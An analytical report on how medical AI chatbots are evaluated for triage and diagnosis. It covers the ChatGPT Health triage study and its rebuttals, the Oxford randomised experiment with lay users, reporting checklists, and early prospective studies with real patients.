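Microsoft announced its results in 2025 in Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, and it announced the *Science* paper in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). A simulation comparing the system with generalists working alone is weak evidence of "superintelligence", even if the diagnostic scores are impressive.

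News coverage can blur the stages further. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Some of the cases came from real emergency patients, which makes them more realistic than exam questions. But the hospital had already treated those patients, so this part of the experiment was an in silico evaluation.

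Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients as well as in simulations. EconoTimes reports that patients at Beth Israel Deaconess will interact with the system while researchers compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. The study would be a silent evaluation if the hospital's staff don't act on the system's output. Microsoft has not given a start date.

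## How far does the test format decide whether a chatbot fails at triage?

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. In February 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Within three weeks, another team argued that the failures came mainly from how the researchers had asked the questions. That team later ran a closer copy of the original test and withdrew part of its argument.

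### How the researchers tested ChatGPT Health

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as lab results and vital signs, making 60 vignettes. The team wrote 16 variants of each vignette by changing the patient's race and gender, whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. Five team members entered the 960 prompts into the ChatGPT Health website on 9–11 January, days after its launch, starting a new conversation each time.

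The prompt resembled an exam question. It listed the patient's details under headings and told the chatbot to use only the information in the message. The chatbot had to give a short explanation, a confidence score and one of four letters:

- **A:** care at home
- **B:** a doctor's appointment within a few weeks
- **C:** a doctor's appointment within 24–48 hours
- **D:** the emergency room, immediately

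If it would normally have asked a question first, it had to pick a letter anyway.

For the reference standard, three physicians on the research team independently chose the right level for each vignette, using published guidelines. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. For half of the vignettes they settled on a single level. For the other half they accepted two neighbouring levels, so either C or D counted as correct for appendicitis. The 52% comes from the half with a single right answer:

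| Correct level | Scenarios | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B | 4 | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C | 5 | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D | 2 | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

### Two emergencies behind the 52%

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 came from four vignettes about two emergencies, an asthma attack and DKA.

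| Emergency | Missed with symptoms only | Missed with test results added |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| DKA | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs but still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours because the patient could speak in full sentences. It made this serious mistake almost every time. The study is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT Health mishandles this asthma case, but much weaker evidence about how it handles emergencies in general.

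Sixteen variants of one asthma case share the same symptoms and the same potential for misjudgement, so they are not 16 independent cases. Similarly, weighing one person 16 times gives a precise weight for that person but a poor estimate of the population's average. One of the journal's reviewers made the same objection, writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations barely affect its answers.

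Statisticians estimate how much information repeated measurements contain with this formula:

> effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number of variants per vignette, and ρ measures how alike the responses to one vignette are. The 64 emergency responses would count as 64 independent cases if ρ were 0 and as four if it were 1. The published counts give a ρ of about 0.6, so the 64 responses contain about as much information as six independent cases.

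If the 64 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 52% miss rate would be roughly 39% to 64%. An interval based on the four vignettes' separate miss rates runs from 0% to 100%. Even that calculation understates the uncertainty, because it treats the two versions of each emergency as independent.

The variants were useful for their main purpose, testing whether details such as race changed the advice for the same illness. The team found no significant effect of race or gender, but acknowledged that it had too little data to rule out a meaningful difference in how often the chatbot under-triaged Black patients.

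After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including these responses would reduce the miss rate to 33 of 192, or 17%, but that isn't a reliable estimate of everyday performance either, because the rate depends on which emergencies the researchers choose. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is developing. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests mostly on the asthma case, because the chatbot handled DKA correctly in 27 of 32 responses.

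### Reassuring relatives and missing crisis messages

A chatbot might underestimate symptoms when a relative or friend plays them down, an effect called anchoring. In vignettes with two acceptable triage levels, the advice differed from the chatbot's baseline answer in 13% of responses with such a statement and 3% without one. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, and almost all the advice stayed within the acceptable range. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with the reassuring statement, though chance could explain the difference. The study therefore doesn't show that these statements caused the missed emergencies.

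The team also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results. When the researchers extended the test to seven scenarios and 224 responses, the banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes.

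In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts show that the alert banner was unreliable, but they are weak evidence that it was inverted. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to people who had active suicidal thoughts and an identified method, 23 of 96 to people with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 to a person with passive thoughts. All 16 came from one scenario, and all 23 from another. Ramaswamy and colleagues also told the reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. This part of the study measured only the banner, so a reply without one might still have urged the person to get help.

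### The reply, and how it changed

David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera published their reply in March. Its original title blamed "evaluation format, not model capability". They tested five models on 17 new scenarios, with 1,275 trials in the exam style and 850 using messages written more like a patient's, with no letters to choose from. Two other language models read the free-text replies and assigned each a level of urgency. The current version, by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gives these results for matched sets of 170 responses per model and format:

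| Model | Exam style | Patient-style message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.5% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| All five | 63.6% | 70.1% |

The team ran ablations, adding or removing one part of the exam format at a time to find out which part mattered. In a small test on asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), GPT-5.2 scored 5 out of 10 when it had to answer with a letter. Adding a word limit, a ban on clarifying questions or an instruction to use only the message made no difference. Replacing the letter with free text raised the score to 10 out of 10.

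A larger test ran one asthma case 25 times for each model in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of the runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while both Claude models were right every time in both formats. The letter format can completely change a model's result, but 25 runs of one case don't show how often that happens across illnesses.

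By October, the team had repeated the test with six models and the original 60 vignettes, and the overall advantage of free text had disappeared:

| Format | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 82% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free-text answer | 79% | 50% |
| Same message, one-letter answer | 84% | 21% |

Free text now appeared to be the most dangerous format in an emergency, although every free-text miss was advice to get care the same day. The original scale has no same-day option between going to the emergency room now and seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and the judges scored the advice as C. In 60% of the misses, the model also told the patient to check something and seek more urgent care depending on the result. That advice could be sensible if the patient checks immediately but dangerous otherwise.

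Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed their title and withdrew the general claim that natural messages improve performance. They still argue that the format strongly affects the measured failure rate, and their new results support this, although the direction of the effect varies. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction also varied among three small open models. With patient-style messages, free text improved accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model and reduced it by 10 in a larger version. The models' internal activity distinguished emergencies from other cases about equally well in both formats while they processed the case, but less well when they chose an answer letter. This suggests that some of the format effect arises when a model turns its assessment into an answer.

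The reply has several weaknesses of its own:

- **A different product.** The team could not get ChatGPT Health in its region, so it tested general models through a direct software connection. The original study's log lists a version of GPT-5 mini as the model behind ChatGPT Health, and that was not among the five in the March experiment.
- **Artificial cases.** Language models wrote the 17 scenarios under a physician's direction, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was also a test subject. For the October test, a single physician checked the rewritten vignettes.
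- **Uneven scoring.** The researchers could read a letter directly, but they relied on language models to interpret free text. Some of the difference between formats may therefore come from the judges.
- **Repeated cases.** The October emergency results rely on the same four vignettes as the original study, and the main statistical tests did not account for repeated use of the same scenarios.

The 17% should be compared with ChatGPT Health's 25% miss rate on the baseline prompts, not with the 52% that the headlines suggest. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the baseline variant of each vignette. ChatGPT Health had missed the emergency on one of those four prompts, whereas the 52% covers all 16 variants.

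### What OpenAI and the original authors answered

An OpenAI spokesperson argued that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Medical Economics. The spokesperson said the company had built the product for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access. Mount Sinai's press release stated that about 40 million people were using "the tool" daily. OpenAI's figure of 40 million was for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole, so the release greatly overstated the number of ChatGPT Health users.

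OpenAI's point about conversation identifies a gap in the test, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health does better when it can ask questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) raises the same objection, that a single snapshot can't show whether a system updates its advice, so the benchmark reveals a patient's information in stages. However, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models judging urgency at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient did no better when given evidence beyond the patient's main complaint. More conversation may not help if the model has already settled on the wrong level of urgency.

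Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to the reply, but they had addressed similar criticism in peer review. One reviewer suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and sorting the answers afterwards. The team kept the letters because they made scoring reproducible, but conceded that the letters could hide more qualified advice. The team also argued that 52% was probably a lower bound, since real users would give less complete information than the vignettes did. That doesn't follow, because incomplete information might make the advice worse but the chance to ask questions might make it better, and the team had tested neither.

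### The same test on OpenEvidence, and a wider test in psychiatry

OpenEvidence is a tool for doctors that searches medical literature before answering. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it the same 960 prompts. It under-triaged in 12.5% of its responses to emergencies, and reassuring statements had no detectable effect on its advice. All the under-triage occurred in prompts with symptoms only, where the rate was 25%. OpenEvidence under-triaged no emergencies when the prompts included test results, whereas ChatGPT Health had done slightly worse on emergencies with test results than without.

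Both products received the same prompts, so the exam format alone can't explain why ChatGPT Health missed so many emergencies. But the comparison depends on the asthma and DKA cases, and the two products differ in their models and sources. OpenEvidence also gave overly urgent advice in 68% of cases suitable for home care. In 65 of the 960 responses, it declined to choose a triage level, and the researchers counted these responses separately. Counting every refusal as an error would have made the tool look less accurate, even though asking for more evidence may sometimes be the right response.

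A study of psychiatric emergencies used a much broader set of cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested the models on 112 vignettes, 28 of them emergencies, mostly in March and April. The models under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval was 1.8% to 15.9% after accounting for repeated vignettes and models. Treating the responses as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of about 4% to 8%.

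Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested free text, asking for a one-sentence recommendation that included when to get any medical assessment. The models missed 3.8% of emergencies in this format, so removing the letter answers made little difference. Asking directly about timing may have made the replies easier to classify than the conditional advice in Fraile Navarro's test. The main problem in both formats was that the models recommended care too urgently. With letter answers, 763 of the 786 errors were of this kind, and the models that missed the fewest emergencies tended to be the most overcautious.

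The low miss rate is compatible with the asthma result because the cases, products and prompts were different. Each psychiatric message contained every fact needed to judge urgency. The median length was 564 words, far more than many people in a crisis would write. The researchers, several of whom work for Microsoft, tested models through a direct software connection. Microsoft's Copilot was not in the test.

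Newer models still under-triage some physical emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### The CONSORT-AI items that matter here

CONSORT-AI did not apply to either side of the ChatGPT Health dispute, because neither team ran a randomised trial. Both teams disclosed their prompts, so neither hid the disagreement. But following the checklist would have made it harder to quote a failure rate without the testing choices that produced it.

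| CONSORT-AI item | Ramaswamy and colleagues | Fraile Navarro and colleagues, October test | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(ii) How investigators prepared the input | Clinicians wrote structured cases | The team rewrote the cases as patients' messages | Would a patient include these facts? |
| 5(iii) Missing information | The chatbot had to choose without asking | One message, with no chance to answer the model | What should happen when a vital fact is missing? |
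| 5(v) Form of the output | One letter, with a short explanation | A letter or free text, depending on the format | Is same-day care an error? |
| 5(vi) Contribution to decisions | Nobody used the advice | Nobody used the advice | What would the patient do next? |

Item 5(v) is the most relevant to the scoring dispute. If the investigators had defined the output in advance in a protocol, they would have had to specify how to score same-day care and advice that depends on a further check. They could then have reported the chatbot's exact recommendation alongside its score, so readers could judge whether each miss was dangerous.

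No change to the prompt can solve the problem that item 5(vi) raises, because both studies end when the chatbot replies. The person with asthma might read the advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, feel worse an hour later and call an ambulance. Someone told to go to the emergency room might stay at home because of the cost or because a relative says it is nothing. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote both pressures into their prompts, but they could measure only whether the chatbot's advice changed, not whether a patient would have followed it.

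## What happens when members of the public use a chatbot to decide what to do?

The tests of ChatGPT Health examined only the chatbot's replies. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) also studied what people decided after reading a chatbot's replies. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. People who consulted a chatbot were no better at choosing where to seek care than people who used their usual sources, and worse at naming what might be wrong. The same chatbots did much better when the researchers gave them the cases directly.

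### How the experiment worked

Each participant read a scenario that began with a line like "You have a persistent headache" and imagined being at home with that problem. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Each gave the symptoms, some facts about the person's life and a medical history. The researchers deliberately included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

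Participants then said which health service they needed, choosing from self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also said which medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

Three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of the five options. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists. A participant got credit for naming any one condition on the combined list, even if their other guesses were wrong.

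The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. Participants in these groups had to consult the chatbot at least once per scenario and could send as many messages as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024.

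### The right answer is lost twice

To test the models without users, the researchers gave each one the full text of every scenario and asked it the same two questions. They also searched the participants' conversations for any relevant condition the chatbot had mentioned.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
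| Participant lists one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

Averaged over the three models, a model working alone would name a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases. In conversation with participants, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 of 100 cases, and the participants wrote one down in no more than 34.

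The first loss, of about 26 cases, occurred between the user and the chatbot. Bean and colleagues interpret it as a sign that users did not pass on necessary information. Some of the loss may instead have occurred because the researchers explicitly asked the models to name conditions, while a participant might have asked only whether to see a doctor.

The second loss was larger, and it happened after the chatbot had already suggested a correct condition. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have given a correct answer about 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at telling the good suggestions from the bad.

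*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study, offers one possible reason. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in a patient's style. The physicians clearly distinguished the better answers from the weaker ones, while the lay people rated all three chatbots favourably and similarly. Lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Ten lay raters, mostly young women in Europe, are too few to establish this for the public at large, but the pattern is what one would expect from the Oxford results.

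The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

### Choosing where to go

For dispositions, however, none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. Across all four groups, 43% of responses matched the doctors' choice, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. GPT-4o users leaned slightly towards more urgent care than the control group did, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so there was little sign that chatbots would cause a surge in needless hospital visits.

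Poor communication explains less of this result, because the models often chose the wrong disposition even when tested alone. They were right only 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who typed in every symptom and followed the advice exactly would still have gone to the wrong place in more than four cases out of ten. Llama 3 did not do significantly better alone than its users did with it. The systematic review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found a similarly narrow gap between lay people and language models in earlier studies. Lay people chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time, and language models tested alone did so 58% to 76% of the time.

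Public summaries of the experiment go further than its results. On their project page, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off not using chatbots". The results support this for naming a condition, but not for deciding what to do, where the groups did about equally well. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, warns that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". This is true, but people who searched the web or relied on their own judgement also underestimated emergencies, and the experiment gives no reason to think those approaches were safer.

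### What went wrong in the conversations

The researchers read 30 transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out information the chatbot needed. The user mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but never did in the other nine.

The chatbots made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, they wrote about a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot gave a user in Britain part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number.

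In the most alarming example, two people with the brain haemorrhage scenario sent the chatbot very similar messages. It told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but Lumley (2026), a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, notes that the person who got the wrong advice had not mentioned how the headache began. A sudden headache is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, so it is reasonable for the advice to change when a message mentions it. The chatbot failed by not asking how the headache began. Lumley points out that doctors have to learn which questions to ask people who don't know which details matter.

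Users also had habits that made it harder for the chatbot to help them. Several asked mainly closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which invited an answer about stress. Two seem to have trusted the chatbot because it came across as a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Some users noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it, so lay people can sometimes correct a chatbot.

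In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) assessed 12 of the conversations using a scale that medical schools have used to judge how applicants talk to patients. Two experts rated each conversation without knowing which model was used or whether the participant had made the right decision. The chatbots were nearly always polite but much worse at "structuring", which includes asking targeted questions at the right time and fitting information to the patient. None of the eight conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3 got a positive rating for structuring. The researchers chose the longest conversations for two of the ten scenarios, so these may have had more problems than most.

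Three transcripts that Amelung and colleagues reproduce show different ways for the information to go missing:

- **No answer to the main question.** One user described abdominal pain so bad that it left them curled up. The chatbot first called the symptoms "likely to be short-lived", then, on learning that they had lasted for months, a cause for concern. The user asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day. Both times, the chatbot replied that it could find no information about this.
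- **A friendly conversation that stopped too soon.** Another user had pain after big meals. The chatbot sympathised, asked about food and stress, and suggested smaller meals. It never asked how many weeks this had been going on. The user had to raise the question of seeing a GP, and the chatbot answered that this was always a good idea for persistent or severe pain.
- **The likely answer buried in a list.** A new mother reported exhaustion, breathlessness, near-fainting and looking pale. The chatbot twice told her to consult a professional before it engaged with her symptoms, then raised the possibility of a heart attack. Later it listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar without ranking them. Anaemia was one of the ten conditions in the experiment and fits her pallor best, but nothing in the reply singled it out.

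In each case, the user had to do the work a doctor does in a consultation. The second conversation was among the most highly rated for sensitivity, so a warmer tone would not have been enough. Amelung and colleagues also doubt that tone should be the priority. They noticed that users often typed single words or changed the subject without explanation, as people do with a search box. They suggest that researchers work on how chatbots collect and provide context rather than on apologies and condolences.

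### Could cheaper tests have predicted this?

An experiment with 1,298 people takes far more effort than a benchmark, so a benchmark that could reveal the same problems would be useful. The researchers tried two substitutes for the experiment, both added after they had registered their plan for it.

For the first, they picked 236 MedQA exam questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the results of the people who had used that model. The models scored higher than their users in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for dispositions, but the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

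Some of the comparisons use very few questions, with only six about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage. Scores based on so few items would correlate weakly with almost anything, so the size of the gap is better evidence than the lack of correlation.

The second substitute used the language model GPT-4o in place of the participants. It played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, talked to one of the three chatbots and answered the two questions. The researchers ran this ten times for each pairing of chatbot and scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

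The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the human participants did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario and chatbot disagreed with one another.

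The simulation hardly identified which scenarios people find hard, which is the least a useful simulation should do. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored ten percentage points higher for dispositions on one scenario than on another, real users scored only about three points higher. For naming conditions, simulated patients' scores had no relationship to real users' scores with any of the models.

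The simulated patients still did far worse at naming conditions than the models did alone (60.7% against 94.9%), though no worse on dispositions. Conversation therefore seems to make naming conditions less accurate even when the "patient" has all the case details and does not lose interest. The experiment tested only one kind of simulated patient, built from a short set of instructions. Researchers could try to write one that forgets, rambles and asks leading questions, but they would need data from real users to check whether it did so realistically.

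### The experiment against the six requirements

| Requirement | Oxford experiment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Mostly met | Adults choosing among five levels of care for an everyday problem, though the researchers chose this use, not the developers |
| Version and access | Partly met | Models named and conversations published, but the main text gives no dated version of GPT-4o |
| Inputs | Mostly met | Participants wrote their own messages, but took the facts from a written scenario |
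| Human–AI interaction | Met | The researchers recorded who the users were, what they typed and what they decided |
| Errors and harms | Partly met | Over- and underestimates of urgency scored separately, but nobody could come to harm |
| Live prospective comparison | Partly met | Planned in advance, randomised and with a comparator, but not live |

This is a much better record than any benchmark's, mostly because of the fourth requirement. Most of the public-facing trials that Ko and colleagues reviewed did not explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions, whereas the Oxford researchers made that the subject of their experiment. They also asked about participants' education, medical expertise and experience with language models, in line with DECIDE-AI. They did not record what participants were inclined to do before opening the chatbot, so the data can't show how often it changed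 someone's mind.

The last two rows are weaker because the participants were not ill. They didn't have to get out of bed, pay for a taxi or wait in an emergency department, and their choices didn't affect their health. The accuracy score also doesn't reflect how dangerous a mistake was. In the brain haemorrhage scenario, choosing the wrong emergency service got the same mark as choosing to stay at home, although only staying at home would be likely to kill. The separate figures for over- and underestimates help with this, but they don't measure harm either.

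Bean and colleagues also used only ten illnesses, which they chose because all are common and easy to describe in ordinary words. The 600 responses per group give a fairly precise picture of how people handle these ten, but the researchers accept that results might differ for rare conditions or unusual symptoms.

### Old models, invented illnesses and paid participants

The most common objection is that the models were out of date. Developers had replaced all three by the time of publication, nearly 16 months after the last response. One of the Oxford researchers, a GP, replies in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions "suggest the same problems remain".

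The evidence for that reply is mixed. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best model got 74% right, and newer models were no better overall, although those trained to reason before answering improved at recognising cases suitable for self-care. That study and the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that choosing the right level of care is still hard for the models themselves. But neither involved human users, so they don't show whether people would now benefit more from the models.

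GPT-4o could already name a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, so more medical knowledge could have added very little. A newer model would have to help by asking about symptoms the user left out or by making its main recommendation hard to miss. Newer models may well do both, though even the physicians in the NOHARM study passed over many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions.

Using invented scenarios could have made participants do better or worse than real patients would. Participants had a tidy written account of their symptoms, which real patients don't, and they felt no pain or fear. But a real patient can answer a follow-up question that the scenario's writer never thought of, and probably cares more about the result. Some of the participants' habits also appear in real conversations, so they were not just a product of the experiment. For *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues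 (2025) collected 11,000 health conversations that people had held with chatbots for their own purposes. These included messages with incomplete context and leading questions that could push a chatbot into agreeing with the user. The dataset can't show what any of those people did next.

Participants earned £2.25 whatever they answered, so some may have rushed. Carelessness alone would not explain the result, because the control group was paid the same and named more conditions. But it could have affected chatbot users more, since typing out a medical history takes more effort than looking up a symptom on the NHS site. Technical faults may also have contributed slightly to the result. The researchers replaced 98 participants whose chatbot failed to respond, but at least one published conversation still contains an empty reply.

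### Has the gap narrowed?

No published experiment appears to have repeated the Oxford comparison with lay users and a leading model from 2026. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, covers 138 articles on uses by patients or the public. Of the 96 about seeking health information, most evaluated the chatbot's output or surveyed people about their views and habits, and few observed what people did.

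The closest comparison to the Oxford experiment uses slightly older data. For *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues recruited 600 lay people in Germany in March 2024. Each participant read one of 27 cases written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again.

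| Advice from | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

The researchers entered the cases into ChatGPT and Ada themselves and showed participants only the results. ChatGPT therefore received the whole description each time, but its advice still didn't help. Participants did improve with Ada, so the ChatGPT result can't be explained by lay people ignoring all computer advice. The researchers had picked Ada because it was one of the best symptom checkers in earlier tests, so the average app might have done worse.

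Kopka and colleagues interviewed 24 other people who used the two systems and heard complaints about generic answers and too much information. When advice contradicted what people already believed, they tended to choose a doctor's visit and a higher level of urgency. They used the chatbot to gather and analyse information but regarded the final decision as their own. Developers also describe the chatbot's role this way.

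Researchers have since tried to fix the first of the two losses by getting chatbots to ask more questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google with a total of 163 people who asked about their own health. Participants valued questions about their situation even when these delayed the answer by several turns. The team then built a "Wayfinding AI" that asks for context first, and in a blinded, randomised comparison people rated it more helpful, relevant and tailored than an ordinary chatbot. But helpfulness ratings are weak evidence that people will make the correct decision, particularly if lay people rate good and mediocre answers much the same.

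A far larger trial may help answer this question. According to Syfrah (2025), a directory that copies trial registry entries, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan assigned people in mainland China to use either DeepSeek or a search engine. Each participant judged one of 48 cases before and after using the tool. AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists the final enrolment as 6,360. The trial finished in July 2025, but neither entry includes results.

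The team registered the trial in November 2025, more than four months after it finished collecting data, so when the results appear, readers won't be able to use the registry entry to check whether the outcomes changed along the way. According to the entry, the team also excluded people who finished implausibly fast, meaning under three minutes in the search group or six in the chatbot group. Someone who took five minutes would count in the search group but not in the chatbot group. If hurried people make worse decisions, that rule would make the chatbot look better than it should.

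A smaller trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan focuses on the problem of communication. According to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, 220 adults will work through medical scenarios with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One is the standard chatbot, and the other is instructed to ask targeted questions before it suggests anything, then set out the possible conditions, how likely each one is, and where to seek care. Both groups may also search the web, but a browser extension will hide any AI summaries.

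The trial began recruiting in July 2026 and should finish in July 2027. Both groups use GPT-4o, so any difference between them will come from the way the model asks and answers questions. The trial will not show how a current model performs, because GPT-4o is one of the three models from the Oxford experiment.

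## What have prospective studies with real patients shown?

Participants in the Oxford experiment only imagined being ill, and those in the Lahore trial will do the same. Other teams have tested systems built on language models with people who had real health problems, mostly since 2025. Nearly all the systems were built for one job, and in most of the studies a professional watched the conversation, checked the advice or saw the patient soon afterwards.

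### A Google chatbot in a Boston clinic

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston from April to November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

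The patients were adults with an urgent care appointment for a single complaint. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. The team excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient chatted with AMIE while a doctor watched the patient's screen over a video call. The doctor had to stop the chat if someone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, AMIE caused significant distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The clinician who would see the patient received the transcript and a summary.

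Of the 114 patients who began, 100 finished the chat and 98 of those went to their appointment. The doctors did not stop any of the chats. Eight weeks later, reviewers used the patients' records to work out each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' about equally, but they found the clinicians' plans for tests and treatment more practical and better value.

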